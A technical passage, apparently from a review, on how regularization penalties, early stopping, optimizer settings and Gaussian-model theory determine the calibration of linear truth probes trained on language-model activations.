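A probe can be close to the best possible accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. At ten items per dimension and τ = 0.5, the unpenalized probe misclassifies 17.4% of new items, and the best classifier possible with the same training data misclassifies 17.3%, but only the unpenalized probe is overconfident. The optimal classifier averages predictions over all weight vectors compatible with the data, weighted by their probability, and is provably calibrated at every score. A logistic fit uses a single weight vector and doesn't account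 for the uncertainty about it. The penalty compensates crudely by shortening that vector.

### Choosing λ by validation error or by validation loss

Researchers usually try several penalties and keep the one with the fewest classification errors or the lowest logistic loss on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues find that these two criteria lead to almost the same test error and test loss, but often to different calibration.

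In most of the settings examined, choosing λ by loss gives better calibration than choosing it by error. At a score of 0.75, choosing by loss makes the classifier significantly less overconfident, and mildly underconfident when training items are scarce relative to dimensions. When n/d is larger and the labels are noisier, choosing by error gives the less overconfident classifier.

The mathematics of the two criteria explains much of this. The number of errors depends only on the position of the boundary. λ influences it by turning or shifting the boundary, and any length that comes along with the best boundary is a by-product. The loss depends on length as well. If one could hold the boundary fixed and vary only the length, the loss would be lowest where

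average of (score − label) × logit = 0,

which is exactly the condition for a calibration slope of 1 when the slope is fitted without an offset. But λ moves the direction and the length together. The penalty with the lowest loss may accept a somewhat wrong length in exchange for a better direction, and a second step that only rescales the logits can then still improve it.

A better-calibrated probe can be less informative about individual items. Clarté and colleagues find that among items the probe scores 0.75, the optimal classifier's scores vary more when the penalty is chosen to minimize loss than when it is chosen to minimize error. Minimizing loss brings the average of those scores closer to 0.75, but the probe then distinguishes less well between items the optimal classifier scores 0.6 and items it scores 0.9.

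### What the Gaussian assumptions leave out

Both analyses assume that activations vary equally in all directions, that the labels depend on a single true direction, and that the decision boundaries pass through the origin. Real activations violate all three assumptions to some degree. If most of their variance lies in a few hundred directions, the effective d is much smaller than the number of entries in the activation vector, and d/n overstates the problem. If the training statements form clusters by topic, a probe can be overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another even when its overall calibration slope is 1.

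Unequal variance also changes the penalty's effect. Moving the logit by a given amount requires a larger weight along a direction in which activations vary little, and the L2 penalty grows with the square of the weight. In a direction with standard deviation s, the effective penalty is λ/s². The penalty therefore suppresses low-variance directions most, even if one of them carries the information about truth. In the isotropic Gaussian model, the penalty affects every direction equally, so the theory does not cover this effect.

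Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that the dependence on n/d also holds in real activations. Their own theorem covers penalized logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where accuracy depends on w only through the ratio of its component along w* to its component perpendicular to w*. They trained probes on subsets of different sizes from three datasets, using two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared held-out accuracy with a predictor based on the theorem. The median correlation over the 12 settings was 0.90 (0.86 for rank correlation). This test is lenient, because they took some of the predictor's inputs from each subset and reported the penalty with the highest rank correlation for each setting. A good fit also doesn't confirm the predictions about calibration, because the test measures only accuracy, which doesn't depend on the length of w in their theorem.

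### How to compare penalties between papers

Papers and programs write the same penalty in different ways. The table converts four common forms into the λ used so far, where n is the number of training items.

| Quantity minimized | Equivalent λ | λ if the setting is 1 and n = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| averaged loss + (λ/2)‖w‖² | λ | 1 |
| averaged loss + α‖w‖² | 2α | 2 |
| summed loss + (λₛ/2)‖w‖² | λₛ/n | 0.00125 |
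| C × summed loss + ½‖w‖² (scikit-learn) | 1/(nC) | 0.00125 |

Gao and colleagues use the first form for their probe. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use the second for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The third comes from medical statistics. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) apply it to clinical data in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*. A "penalty of 1" can therefore differ in strength by a factor of 1,600, depending on the form. Gao and colleagues also switch forms within their paper. For their experiment on subsets of different sizes, they report 1/C, with values from 1/3 to 100,000. Those values have to be divided by n to be comparable with the λ in their main formula.

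In the summed forms, the penalty also depends on the amount of training data. At a fixed C, going from 800 to 8,000 items cuts λ to a tenth.

The scale of the activations matters even more. If we multiply every activation by k, weights k times smaller produce the same logits, and their squared length is k² times smaller. The same λ then has the effect of λ/k². If the two items in the earlier example are at +10 and −10, λ = 0.1 has the effect that λ = 0.001 had before, and the true item's score rises from 0.84 to 0.995. If they are at +0.1 and −0.1, the score falls to 0.51.

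Shifting and scaling each entry of the activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called standardization, removes this dependence on the overall scale. Šinkovec and colleagues consider it necessary whenever one penalty covers all weights. Gao and colleagues standardize using means and standard deviations from the training items alone, to keep test-set information from leaking and to prevent a few high-variance entries from dominating the choice of λ. But standardized entries are still correlated, so some directions vary much more than others.

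Even with standardized activations, the default setting of C = 1 is not a strong penalty. Šinkovec and colleagues point out that an L2 penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with mean zero on each weight. In scikit-learn's form, the variance of that prior is C. A standardized activation with 4,096 entries has a typical squared length of 4,096, so under C = 1 the prior standard deviation of the logit is √4,096 = 64. This prior implies that, before any training, most scores would be almost indistinguishable from 0 or 1. A prior standard deviation of 2, which puts most scores between 0.02 and 0.98, would require C to be about 0.001.

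### How RAPTOR picks its penalty

Gao and colleagues choose λ for their RAPTOR probe separately for each language model, dataset and layer. They standardize the activations and fit the probe with 100 penalties, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, which correspond to scikit-learn C values from 0.0001 to 100. They keep the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, then refit the probe on the training and validation items together, reducing λ in proportion to the increase in items so that C stays the same.

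The published pseudocode starts with the strongest penalty and switches to a weaker one only if its validation accuracy is strictly higher, so ties go to the stronger penalty. Ties should be common, because accuracy on a few hundred validation items can take only a few hundred values, and neighboring penalties often produce the same errors. On an easy dataset, a large part of the grid may tie.

The paper's comparison with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n (equivalent to C = 1) supports this. Across the 36 model-dataset combinations, tuning the penalty raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points. On the hate-speech dataset with Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.0%. On Cities, the tuned and fixed versions differed by at most 0.4 points on all six models, and the fixed penalty was sometimes ahead, so accuracy offers little basis for choosing a penalty on that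 dataset.

The scores could still differ greatly. A rough calculation uses 960 training items, half of them true, with 4,096 standardized entries each. If the label explains 5% of the variance of each entry on average, and we ignore the spread of activations within each class, the problem reduces to the two-point example with the items √(0.05 × 4,096) ≈ 14.3 from the boundary on either side.

| Setting | λ | Logit of the average true item | Score |
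|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in RAPTOR's grid (C = 0.0001) | 10.4 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Fixed penalty (C = 1) | 0.00104 | 9.9 | 0.99995 |
| Weakest in the grid (C = 100) | 0.0000104 | 14.1 | 0.9999993 |

If such a probe classified 99% of new statements correctly, it would be underconfident at the first setting and overconfident at the other two, a difference that validation accuracy would not show.

We can therefore infer fairly safely that RAPTOR's tie-breaking rule makes its scores less sharp than the opposite rule would, especially on easy datasets. It remains an open question whether the rule also makes them better calibrated. Gao and colleagues evaluate accuracy, stability of direction and the computation needed for training, and the length of w matters little or not at all for these.

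### Tuning on separated data

Šinkovec and colleagues found that when researchers tune the penalty on separated data, the usual criteria can select a penalty of zero, which brings back the infinite weights that the penalty was supposed to prevent. For a simple model with categorical inputs, they showed that this always happens under complete separation. The unpenalized fit also predicts the held-out items perfectly, so no penalty can lower the error further.

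One of their examples concerns 79 patients with endometrial cancer. Every patient with a certain feature, neovascularization, had a high-grade tumor. In a model with this feature alone, the selected penalty (in the summed form) depended heavily on the criterion:

| Criterion | Selected penalty | Weight of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out logistic loss | 0 | infinite |
| Held-out squared error | 0.02 | 7.5 |
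| Akaike information criterion | 0.03 | 7.2 |
| Estimated error of the weights | 0.51 | 4.7 |
| Held-out classification error | anything from 0 to 20 | undetermined |

In the last row, all the penalties that the authors searched tied. They chose the smallest, which was zero, whereas RAPTOR's rule would have chosen the largest. When classification error is the criterion, how the code breaks ties can therefore determine whether the weight is infinite or heavily shrunken. The authors call the criterion questionable because it rarely has a unique optimum. They also warn that software may construct the list of candidate penalties automatically, so a researcher may not notice that the "optimal" penalty is just the smallest on the list.

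The fourth criterion, which they propose themselves, minimizes an estimate of the squared error in the weights. They prove that it always selects a positive penalty. They designed it for interpreting medical risk factors, so it aims for accurate weights and does not directly control calibration.

The cancer study had three inputs, and the paper's separate simulations used at most 15 inputs and 80 to 500 cases, whereas a truth probe has far more inputs. Tuning by logistic loss should be less likely to select a zero penalty for most truth probes. As λ approaches zero on separable data, the loss of any held-out item on the wrong side of the limiting boundary goes to infinity, so a single such item rules out a zero penalty. If the probe classifies only 75% of new items correctly, there will be many such items. On Cities, where accuracy is around 99%, a small validation set may contain none, and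 the loss may then keep falling as λ shrinks. This reasoning is compatible with a result from Šinkovec and colleagues, who found that adding irrelevant inputs led to stronger penalties, which made tuning by loss work better for the feature that caused separation. They take this as a reason to trust the criterion more in high dimensions.

### Penalties in recent probing papers

Recent papers differ in both the value of the penalty and how they choose it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fixes a weight decay of 0.1 in advance. This would be equivalent to λ = 0.1 under plain gradient descent on the averaged loss, run to convergence, but some optimizers apply weight decay in a way that isn't equivalent. Gao and colleagues tune the penalty by validation accuracy and use C = 1 for comparison. Wang and colleagues tune α on held-out sentences, then evaluate their grammaticality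 probe by how it ranks sentences, which does not depend on the length of w.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, use ridge regression to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly from the activation at the end of the prompt. Ridge regression fits a linear function to the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty, and has no sigmoid. Miao and Ungar try a broad range of penalties and keep the one that performs best on validation data. A strong penalty pulls the predictions towards the average label, much as it pulls a logistic probe's scores towards the base rate. They then apply isotonic regression, which replaces each output with a value fitted to held-out results while preserving the order. This step uses only the order of the outputs, so it discards the scale the penalty gave them. The penalty can still affect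 the final confidence estimates by changing the probe's direction and therefore the ranking.

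## Theory and simulation of early stopping

Stopping gradient descent early limits a probe's confidence because the weights start at zero, where every score is 0.5, and need time to grow. If the classes are balanced, the first step of size η gives

w = (η/4) × (mean true activation − mean false activation).

This is the direction of a very heavily penalized probe, and η sets the length. For later steps, an inequality from Wu and colleagues (given below) implies that ‖w‖ is at most √(2t ln 2) if the steps are small enough, where t is the training time (step size times number of steps). At t = 100 this cap is 11.8, exactly the cap that a penalty of λ = 0.01 imposes.

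A probe stopped very early is underconfident, as long as the activations carry some information about truth. With enough further training on separable data, it becomes overconfident unless its accuracy on new items is perfect. Suppose again, in the two-point example, that 84% of new items with activation +1 are true. The probe classifies these items the same way throughout training, but its score for them rises from 0.61 at t = 1, which is too low, to 0.84 at t = 5.8, which matches the share that are true, and then to 0.99 at t = 100, which is too high.

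### What the right stopping time achieves

Wu and colleagues study noisy labels with separable training data. They assume Gaussian activations and labels that follow a logistic model with true weights w*. They measure calibration more strictly than the ECE does, by averaging the squared gap between the probe's score and the true probability for each activation. A probe that scores everything 0.5 therefore does badly on this measure.

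Their simplest stopping rule ends training at the first step where the training loss is as low as that of w*. A more general version replaces w* with its k most important components and lets k grow with the number of training items n. With this rule, the probe's logistic loss on new items approaches the lowest possible value as n grows. The scores must then approach the true probabilities, because the mean squared gap between them is at most half the excess loss, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds that lowest value. For example, if the excess loss is 0.02, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.1.

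Without early stopping, the probe's weights grow forever during gradient descent while their direction settles. This causes the unbounded loss and lasting calibration error mentioned earlier. Even a probe that settled on exactly the right direction would still have these problems, because its score for every activation off the boundary would approach 0 or 1, while the true probability lay somewhere in between.

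Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 1,000 training items in 2,000 dimensions. The variance of the i-th dimension is 1/i², and the true weights w* are 1 in the first 100 dimensions and 0 in the rest. The true logit has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so even a perfect probe would be right only about 71% of the time. The loss and the error rate on new items both came close to their best possible values at a suitable stopping time, then rose again as descent approached a perfect fit to the training labels. The average loss of w* is about 0.56, so the simplest rule would stop when the training loss is near that value.

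The rise in the error rate means that training too long also harms the probe's direction, which rescaling can't repair. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for problems where truth depends on few directions and the number of dimensions exceeds n by a factor of order ln n. On such problems, any linear classifier with no training errors has an error rate at least a constant times 1/√(ln n) above the best possible. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, if w* has finite length, about 16 times as many items halve the upper bound on the excess error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are unknown, so the theorems don't determine how much accuracy a probe with 800 training items would lose.

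Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, use a model that looks more like a truth-probe dataset, in which the two classes form Gaussian clouds and a fixed share of the labels is wrong. In their simulation with 972 items, 3,888 dimensions and 10% wrong labels, the error rate on new items again fell and then rose. They prove that when the variances decay fast enough across directions, the excess error of gradient descent stopped at a suitable time shrinks as fast as any classifier's can as the number of items n grows.

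Wrong labels also limit how well early stopping can calibrate a probe. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the observed frequency of "true" stays between 0.1 and 0.9, but whenever training stops, a linear probe with nonzero weights still gives scores near 1 to activations far enough on the "true" side of its boundary. Wu and colleagues likewise guarantee calibration only if the labels follow a logistic model. Otherwise, they prove only that the loss approaches the best a linear probe can reach.

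### Pairing a stopping time with a penalty

The inequality behind these results compares the stopped weights w(t) with any other vector u:

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2t) + loss(w(t)) ≤ loss(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

Setting u to zero gives the cap on length above. The right-hand side is the penalized loss of u with λ = 1/t, which suggests pairing each training time t with that penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that, under this pairing, the stopped weight vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalized one, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. These bounds hold at every stopping time and for any smooth convex loss. Rescaling the activations preserves the pairing because it changes the effective t and the effective 1/λ by the same factor.

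For confidence, these limits are loose. Where the penalized probe has a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88, a stopped probe with the same direction could have a logit anywhere from 1.17 to 6.83, and so a score from 0.76 to 0.999. Actual differences seem to be much smaller. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, ran logistic regressions on simulated data, with both more and fewer items than dimensions, and found that stopped and penalized solutions matched closely in training loss, prediction risk and the paths they followed. (Their penalty lacks the factor ½, so their λ = 1/t is λ = 2/t in the form used here.)

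In the two-point example the match can be exact. The penalized weight satisfies λw(1 + e^w) = 1, so e^w = 1/(λw) − 1. Gradient flow reaches weight w at time t = w + e^w − 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = 1/(λw) + w − 2.

| λ | Penalized weight (score) | Time t that gives the same weight | Weight (score) at t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 (0.60) | 0.9 | 0.44 (0.61) |
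| 0.1 | 1.63 (0.84) | 5.8 | 2.18 (0.90) |
| 0.01 | 3.36 (0.97) | 31 | 4.57 (0.990) |
| 0.001 | 5.25 (0.995) | 194 | 6.90 (0.9990) |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 (0.9993) | 1,388 | 9.21 (0.9999) |

With λ = 1/t, the stopped probe is more confident than the penalized probe in every row, but its weight is at most 1.4 times as long. When the penalty is weak, the gap between their logits is close to ln w. At λ = 0.001 the gap is 1.7, so the penalized score is about five times as far from 1 as the stopped score.

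### Where the two paths separate

In one dimension, the solutions from early stopping and an L2 penalty can differ only in length, but in more dimensions they can also differ in direction. Least-squares regression with uncorrelated directions is the easiest case to see. Along a direction with variance s², gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−s²t) of the full solution by time t, while an L2 penalty of λ = 1/t fits a fraction s²t/(1 + s²t). These fractions are nearly equal when s²t = 0.1, at 0.095 and 0.091, but are 0.993 and 0.833 when s²t = 5. Early stopping therefore leaves high-variance directions almost unshrunk while still suppressing low-variance ones, whereas the penalty's shrinkage changes more gradually with variance.

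*Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that the two methods are equivalent in this linear setting only if each direction gets its own penalty, chosen from its variance and step size. However, using a single penalty makes little difference in practice. According to *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018), the risk of optimally stopped gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of an optimally tuned single penalty.

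For logistic regression on separable data, the early-stopping and penalty paths both converge to the maximum-margin direction, so the angle between them shrinks to zero. The distance between them can also shrink to zero, depending on the support vectors, which are the training items nearest the boundary and determine its position. Wu and colleagues prove that if the support vectors span the same space as all the training activations, each stopping time can be matched to a penalty so that the distance goes to zero even though both weight vectors grow without limit. This condition often holds in high dimensions, where every training item may be a support vector.

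Their counterexample has two items with the same label, at (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Only the first item determines the boundary, and the two paths grow at slightly different rates in the second coordinate. However points on the two paths are matched, the distance between them grows at least in proportion to ln ln ‖w‖. This is very small relative to the length of the vectors, since ln ln 1,000 is about 1.9. Even this worst case therefore hardly affects a comparison of sharpness.

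### Choosing when to stop

The theoretical stopping rules require the true weights, so nobody can apply them to a real probe. The rule of Buna and colleagues stops training once w is four times as long as the best classifier's weight vector, which is also unknown. They call it an existence result and note that rules based on data alone are harder to analyze for classification than for regression, partly because training minimizes logistic loss while the goal is a low error rate.

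In practice, researchers stop training based on performance on held-out data or after a fixed number of steps. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trained language-model probes for five epochs (passes over the training data), evaluated them every quarter epoch, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Selecting by validation accuracy could have given a different checkpoint. As with the choice of λ, many checkpoints may tie on accuracy when the dataset is easy, and the probe's sharpness then depends on whether the code keeps the first or the last of them.

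Validation loss does respond to length, but *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping at its minimum is also a compromise. The paper splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the scores. The two errors generally reach their minimums at different times. In the paper's theory for penalized logistic regression on two Gaussian clouds, the order depends on how the information is spread over the activation. If most directions are about equally informative, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first, so the probe is already overconfident by the time it separates the classes best. If a few informative directions are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first, and the probe is still underconfident at that point.

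Their solution is to rescale the logits at every checkpoint, keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after rescaling, and use the rescaled scores. In their theoretical examples, this lowers the final loss by 2% in one typical case and by up to 25% in others. In experiments on tabular data, stopping on accuracy often gave a high loss even after rescaling. The results were noisier and less clear for small or easy datasets, which matters here because many truth-probe datasets are small and easy.

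Stopping on the ECE directly is riskier, because an untrained probe already has an ECE of zero when the classes are balanced. A less extreme form of this problem appears in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), which compares stopping criteria for an image classifier trained for 350 epochs. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE (epoch 151) improved test calibration but significantly raised the test error.

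### Optimizers and iteration caps as hidden regularizers

How much a fixed number of steps limits confidence depends on the step size. In plain gradient descent, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 give a hundred times the training time (number of steps times step size) of 1,000 steps of size 0.001. If a paper reports the number of steps but not the step size, readers can't work out the effective penalty.

Many probes use Adam or its variant AdamW, for which λ = 1/t doesn't hold. These optimizers rescale each weight's gradient, so a step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. The learning rate times the number of steps therefore roughly caps the total change in each weight. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports 1,000 AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, which gives a cap of about 0.1. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses the same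 number of steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which gives a cap of about 1.

The Gemini recipe also lists a weight decay of 0.003, which has almost no effect. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay, here 0.0000003, which adds up to 0.03% over the whole run. The short training and small learning rate limit the weights far more. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, used no explicit L2 term and tuned the weight decay, and every selected probe had a decay of zero. For one probe on the model Kimi K3, switching from AdamW with a declining learning rate to the Muon optimizer with a constant one lowered the validation loss from 0.346 to 0.303 and raised the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946. The change in AUROC shows that the switch affected the ranking of items as well as the scale of the scores.

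Solvers such as lbfgs, scikit-learn's default, choose their own step lengths from the curvature of the loss, so their iteration count has no fixed equivalent in λ either. According to watex's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic*, a copy of scikit-learn's code, lbfgs stops when no component of the gradient exceeds the tolerance. As in the two-point example, this determines the confidence on separable data without a penalty. If the boundary passes through the origin at a distance of at least γ from every training item, and the loss is averaged over items, the average gap between score and label on the training set is at most

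tolerance × √d / γ.

With the default tolerance of 0.0001, d = 4,096 and γ = 6.4 (a tenth of the typical length of a standardized activation), the gap is at most 0.001. If the solver reaches its iteration cap first, the weights will usually be shorter and the scores less extreme. Lemaître (2019), in *No convergence warning in logistic regression*, explains that lbfgs then issues a warning, and that the fitted model's n_iter_ attribute helps to check convergence. Raising the cap until the warning disappears therefore also makes an unpenalized probe more confident.

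This applies to at least one published truth probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that its released code fits a logistic regression with no penalty. In a replication, training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 whether C was 0.01, 0.1, 1 or infinite, so one could learn almost nothing from accuracy about how the penalty affected the scores. By contrast, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists λ = 10 and a cap of 1,000 lbfgs iterations for its logistic probes. With these settings, lbfgs probably reaches the minimum of the penalized loss well before the cap, so the penalty would determine the scale.

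## How mass-mean and linear discriminant probes get their scale under a Gaussian model

The weights of mass-mean and linear discriminant probes come directly from averages over the training activations. There is no iterative training, so no stopping time or iteration cap affects the scores. In a raw mass-mean probe, these averages give the logits an arbitrary scale. A discriminant probe has the right scale if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the training set is large compared with d.

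### Two probes from one difference of means

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the true items, μ₋ that of the false items, and θ = μ₊ − μ₋ their difference (θ no longer stands for an angle). Marks and Tegmark turn θ into a probe in two ways:

mass-mean: score = σ(θᵀh)

discriminant: score = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h)

θᵀh is another way of writing θ·h. Σ is the within-class covariance, which they compute by subtracting from each activation the mean of its own class. They use the discriminant on held-out statements of the same kind as the training data and the plain mass-mean probe on other datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?* supports this choice. Its discriminant probes did better than difference-of-means probes on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, and Marks reported the same pattern in a comment.

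### The correct log-odds for two Gaussian classes

Suppose true items have activations distributed as N(μ₊, Σ), false items as N(μ₋, Σ), and a share π of items is true. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an item with activation h is true are the difference between the two log densities plus ln(π/(1 − π)). Each log density is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) plus a constant that is the same for both classes. Multiplying out gives a term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h in both, which cancels. What remains is linear in h:

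log-odds = θᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) + ln(π/(1 − π)), where m = (μ₊ + μ₋)/2.

The discriminant's weight vector Σ⁻¹θ therefore has the right length as well as the right direction. Given unlimited data, unpenalized logistic regression would find the same vector, because it searches all linear log-odds and the true one is among them. Marks and Tegmark state this agreement for the direction only, with the logistic weights fixed at length 1. (Strictly, fixing the length acts like an L2 penalty and can itself tilt the direction, so the agreement is exact only when the length is free.)

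The squared Mahalanobis distance D² = θᵀΣ⁻¹θ measures how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. If the classes are balanced, the correct logits are normally distributed with variance D² and mean D²/2 for true items and −D²/2 for false items. The accuracy is then Φ(D/2) and the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| D | Accuracy | AUROC | Logit of the average true item | Score |
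|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 8 | 0.9997 |

Under this model, a probe's accuracy determines how close its scores should be to 0 or 1. An accuracy of 97%, typical for simple true/false datasets, corresponds to an average logit of about 7. The medical probes' accuracies of 64% to 74% correspond to average logits between 0.26 and 0.83, or scores between 0.56 and 0.70.

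### Why the raw mass-mean logit has no probabilistic scale

Take a mass-mean probe with the correct offset, so that its logit is z = θᵀ(h − m). Within each class, z is normal with mean θᵀθ/2 or −θᵀθ/2 and variance θᵀΣθ. Applying Bayes' rule to the single number z gives

log-odds = (θᵀθ / θᵀΣθ) × z.

The factor in brackets is the calibration slope. It equals 1/s², where s² is the within-class variance of the activations along the probe's direction.

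Suppose this variance is 4 and the class means are 4 apart. The average true item then has a raw logit of 8 and a score of 0.9997. The slope is 1/4, so the calibrated logit is only 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Dividing every activation by 4 reduces the variance to 1/4 and the distance between the means to 1. The average true item then has a raw logit of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. The slope is now 4, so the calibrated logit is still 2. The first probe is overconfident and the second is underconfident, even though both classify 84% of items correctly and make the same mistakes.

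Multiplying all activations by k multiplies the raw mass-mean logits by k² but leaves the discriminant's logits unchanged, because Σ⁻¹ shrinks by a factor of k². Marks and Tegmark describe the discriminant as a mass-mean probe applied after whitening, which changes coordinates so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction. In those coordinates, the mass-mean slope is 1.

Standardizing each entry of the activation does not make the variance along θ equal to 1. The variance along a given direction can still be anywhere between 0 and d, the number of entries. Marks and Tegmark found that almost all linearly accessible information about truth lies in the top few principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. If the within-class variance along θ were 5% of a total of 4,096, it would be about 205, and a raw logit of 410 would have to be divided by 205 to give the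 correct logit of 2.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) warn in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that mean-difference probes measure distances from a boundary, and that a sigmoid maps these distances to values between 0 and 1 without making them calibrated probabilities. Under the Gaussian model, dividing the logits by s² before applying the sigmoid makes the probabilities calibrated, apart from sampling error.

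The repaired mass-mean probe can still be much less sharp than the discriminant. Suppose an activation has two entries with within-class variance 1 and within-class correlation 0.8, and the class means differ by 2 in the first entry only. The mass-mean probe uses only the first entry, reaches 84% accuracy, and gives the average true item a logit of 2. The discriminant subtracts 0.8 times the second entry from the first, which cancels their shared variation. This raises D² to 4/(1 − 0.64) = 11.1, accuracy to 95%, and the average true item's logit to 5.6, which corresponds to a score of 0.996. Both probes are calibrated on the same activations, so calibration alone does not determine which score a researcher should read as the language model's confidence.

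### Errors in the offset

Marks and Tegmark center each dataset by subtracting its mean, so their two formulas contain no offset. On uncentered activations, a mass-mean logit is off by θᵀm. In the example with variance 4, if the midpoint m between the classes lies 3 units from the origin in the direction of θ, every logit is 12 too high. The average false item then has a logit of 4 instead of −8 and a score of 0.98. The AUROC stays the same, but accuracy falls from 84% to 65%.

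Subtracting the overall mean puts the boundary at the midpoint between the class means only if the classes are balanced. If 80% of items are true, the overall mean lies 0.3θ from the midpoint, toward the true class. For a discriminant with D² = 4, this makes every logit 1.2 too low, and leaving out the log prior ratio, ln 4, lowers it by another 1.4. An item at the midpoint has an 80% chance of being true but scores 0.23.

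Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem on their cities data, where each city appears in one true and one false statement. They leave choosing an offset that works across datasets to future work, because many of their training sets did not determine the best one. When two classes lie far apart, a wide range of offsets classifies the training items equally well, but each offset gives different scores.

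### Overconfidence from finite samples

A real probe has to estimate the means and the covariance. If Σ is known, we can choose coordinates in which it is the identity. With n training items, half of them true, each estimated class mean has an error variance of 2/n per entry, so the difference between them has an error variance of 4/n per entry. When the dimension d is large, the error in this difference is nearly perpendicular to θ and adds about 4d/n to the squared length of the estimate.

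The class averages of the logit remain about D² apart, because the perpendicular error does not contribute to the gap between them. The variance within each class equals the squared length of the estimate, which is now D² + 4d/n. The slope is the gap divided by the variance:

slope = D² / (D² + 4d/n).

With D² = 4 and d = n, the slope is 0.5. The estimated weight vector is 1.4 times too long and points 45 degrees away from the correct one. The error in direction also lowers accuracy from 84% to 76%.

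With balanced classes, the gap and variance derived above give this probe an error rate of Φ(−D²/(2√(D² + 4d/n))). *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) gives the same rate in its limit for a known covariance.

If the covariance also has to be estimated, call the estimate S. Some of its variances come out too small by chance, and inverting S turns them into weights that are too large. Wang and Jiang give the exact averages, which for large n and d are approximately

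average of S⁻¹ ≈ Σ⁻¹/(1 − d/n)

average of S⁻¹ΣS⁻¹ ≈ Σ⁻¹/(1 − d/n)³.

The S⁻¹ average stretches the gap between the classes, and the S⁻¹ΣS⁻¹ average stretches the variance. Dividing gap by variance multiplies the slope by a further factor of (1 − d/n)². The resulting error rate again agrees with their theorem. For D² = 4, where a perfect probe would reach 84% accuracy, the formulas give:

| Training items per dimension | Slope, covariance known | Slope, covariance estimated | Accuracy, covariance estimated |
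|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 72% |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 59% |

With two training items per dimension, when the probe gives a logit of 6 (a score of 0.998), the calibrated logit is 1 (0.73). These numbers are calculated from the Gaussian model, not measured on probes. When d/n is small, the slope falls short of 1 by about (2 + 4/D²) × d/n, so the overconfidence is proportional to d/n, as it is for unpenalized logistic regression. At two items per dimension, however, unpenalized logistic regression would have no finite solution, because the training data would almost certainly be separable.

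Unequal class sizes add a further error in the offset. Wang and Jiang show that the discriminant's estimated boundary is biased in favor of the larger class. With 800 true items, 200 false ones and 200 dimensions, every logit is 0.47 too high on average, according to their formula. Moran and Murphy proposed in 1979 to correct this bias by subtracting it from the logits.

### More dimensions than training items

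The within-class sample covariance of n items in two classes has rank at most n − 2. LLaMA-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and Marks and Tegmark trained on about 1,197 of their 1,496 city statements. The estimated within-class variance is therefore zero in at least 3,925 directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

One way to handle this is to use a generalized inverse, which ignores the zero-variance directions. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) proves that a classifier built this way stays worse than the best possible one, even if the true mean difference is known. The lower bound on its excess error contains the factor 1 − √(n/d), so the bound does not shrink to zero if d and n grow in proportion.

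The usual remedy is shrinkage, which adds a constant to the estimated variance in every direction before inverting. Wang and Jiang use (S + λI)⁻¹. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis Classifiers* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) uses (I + γS)⁻¹. If γ = 1/λ, the two formulas give the same direction, but the second gives weights λ times those of the first. With balanced classes, the two probes then classify every item identically but can give very different scores. Under heavy shrinkage, the second probe approaches the raw mass-mean probe, with its arbitrary scale, while the first gives every item a score near 0.5.

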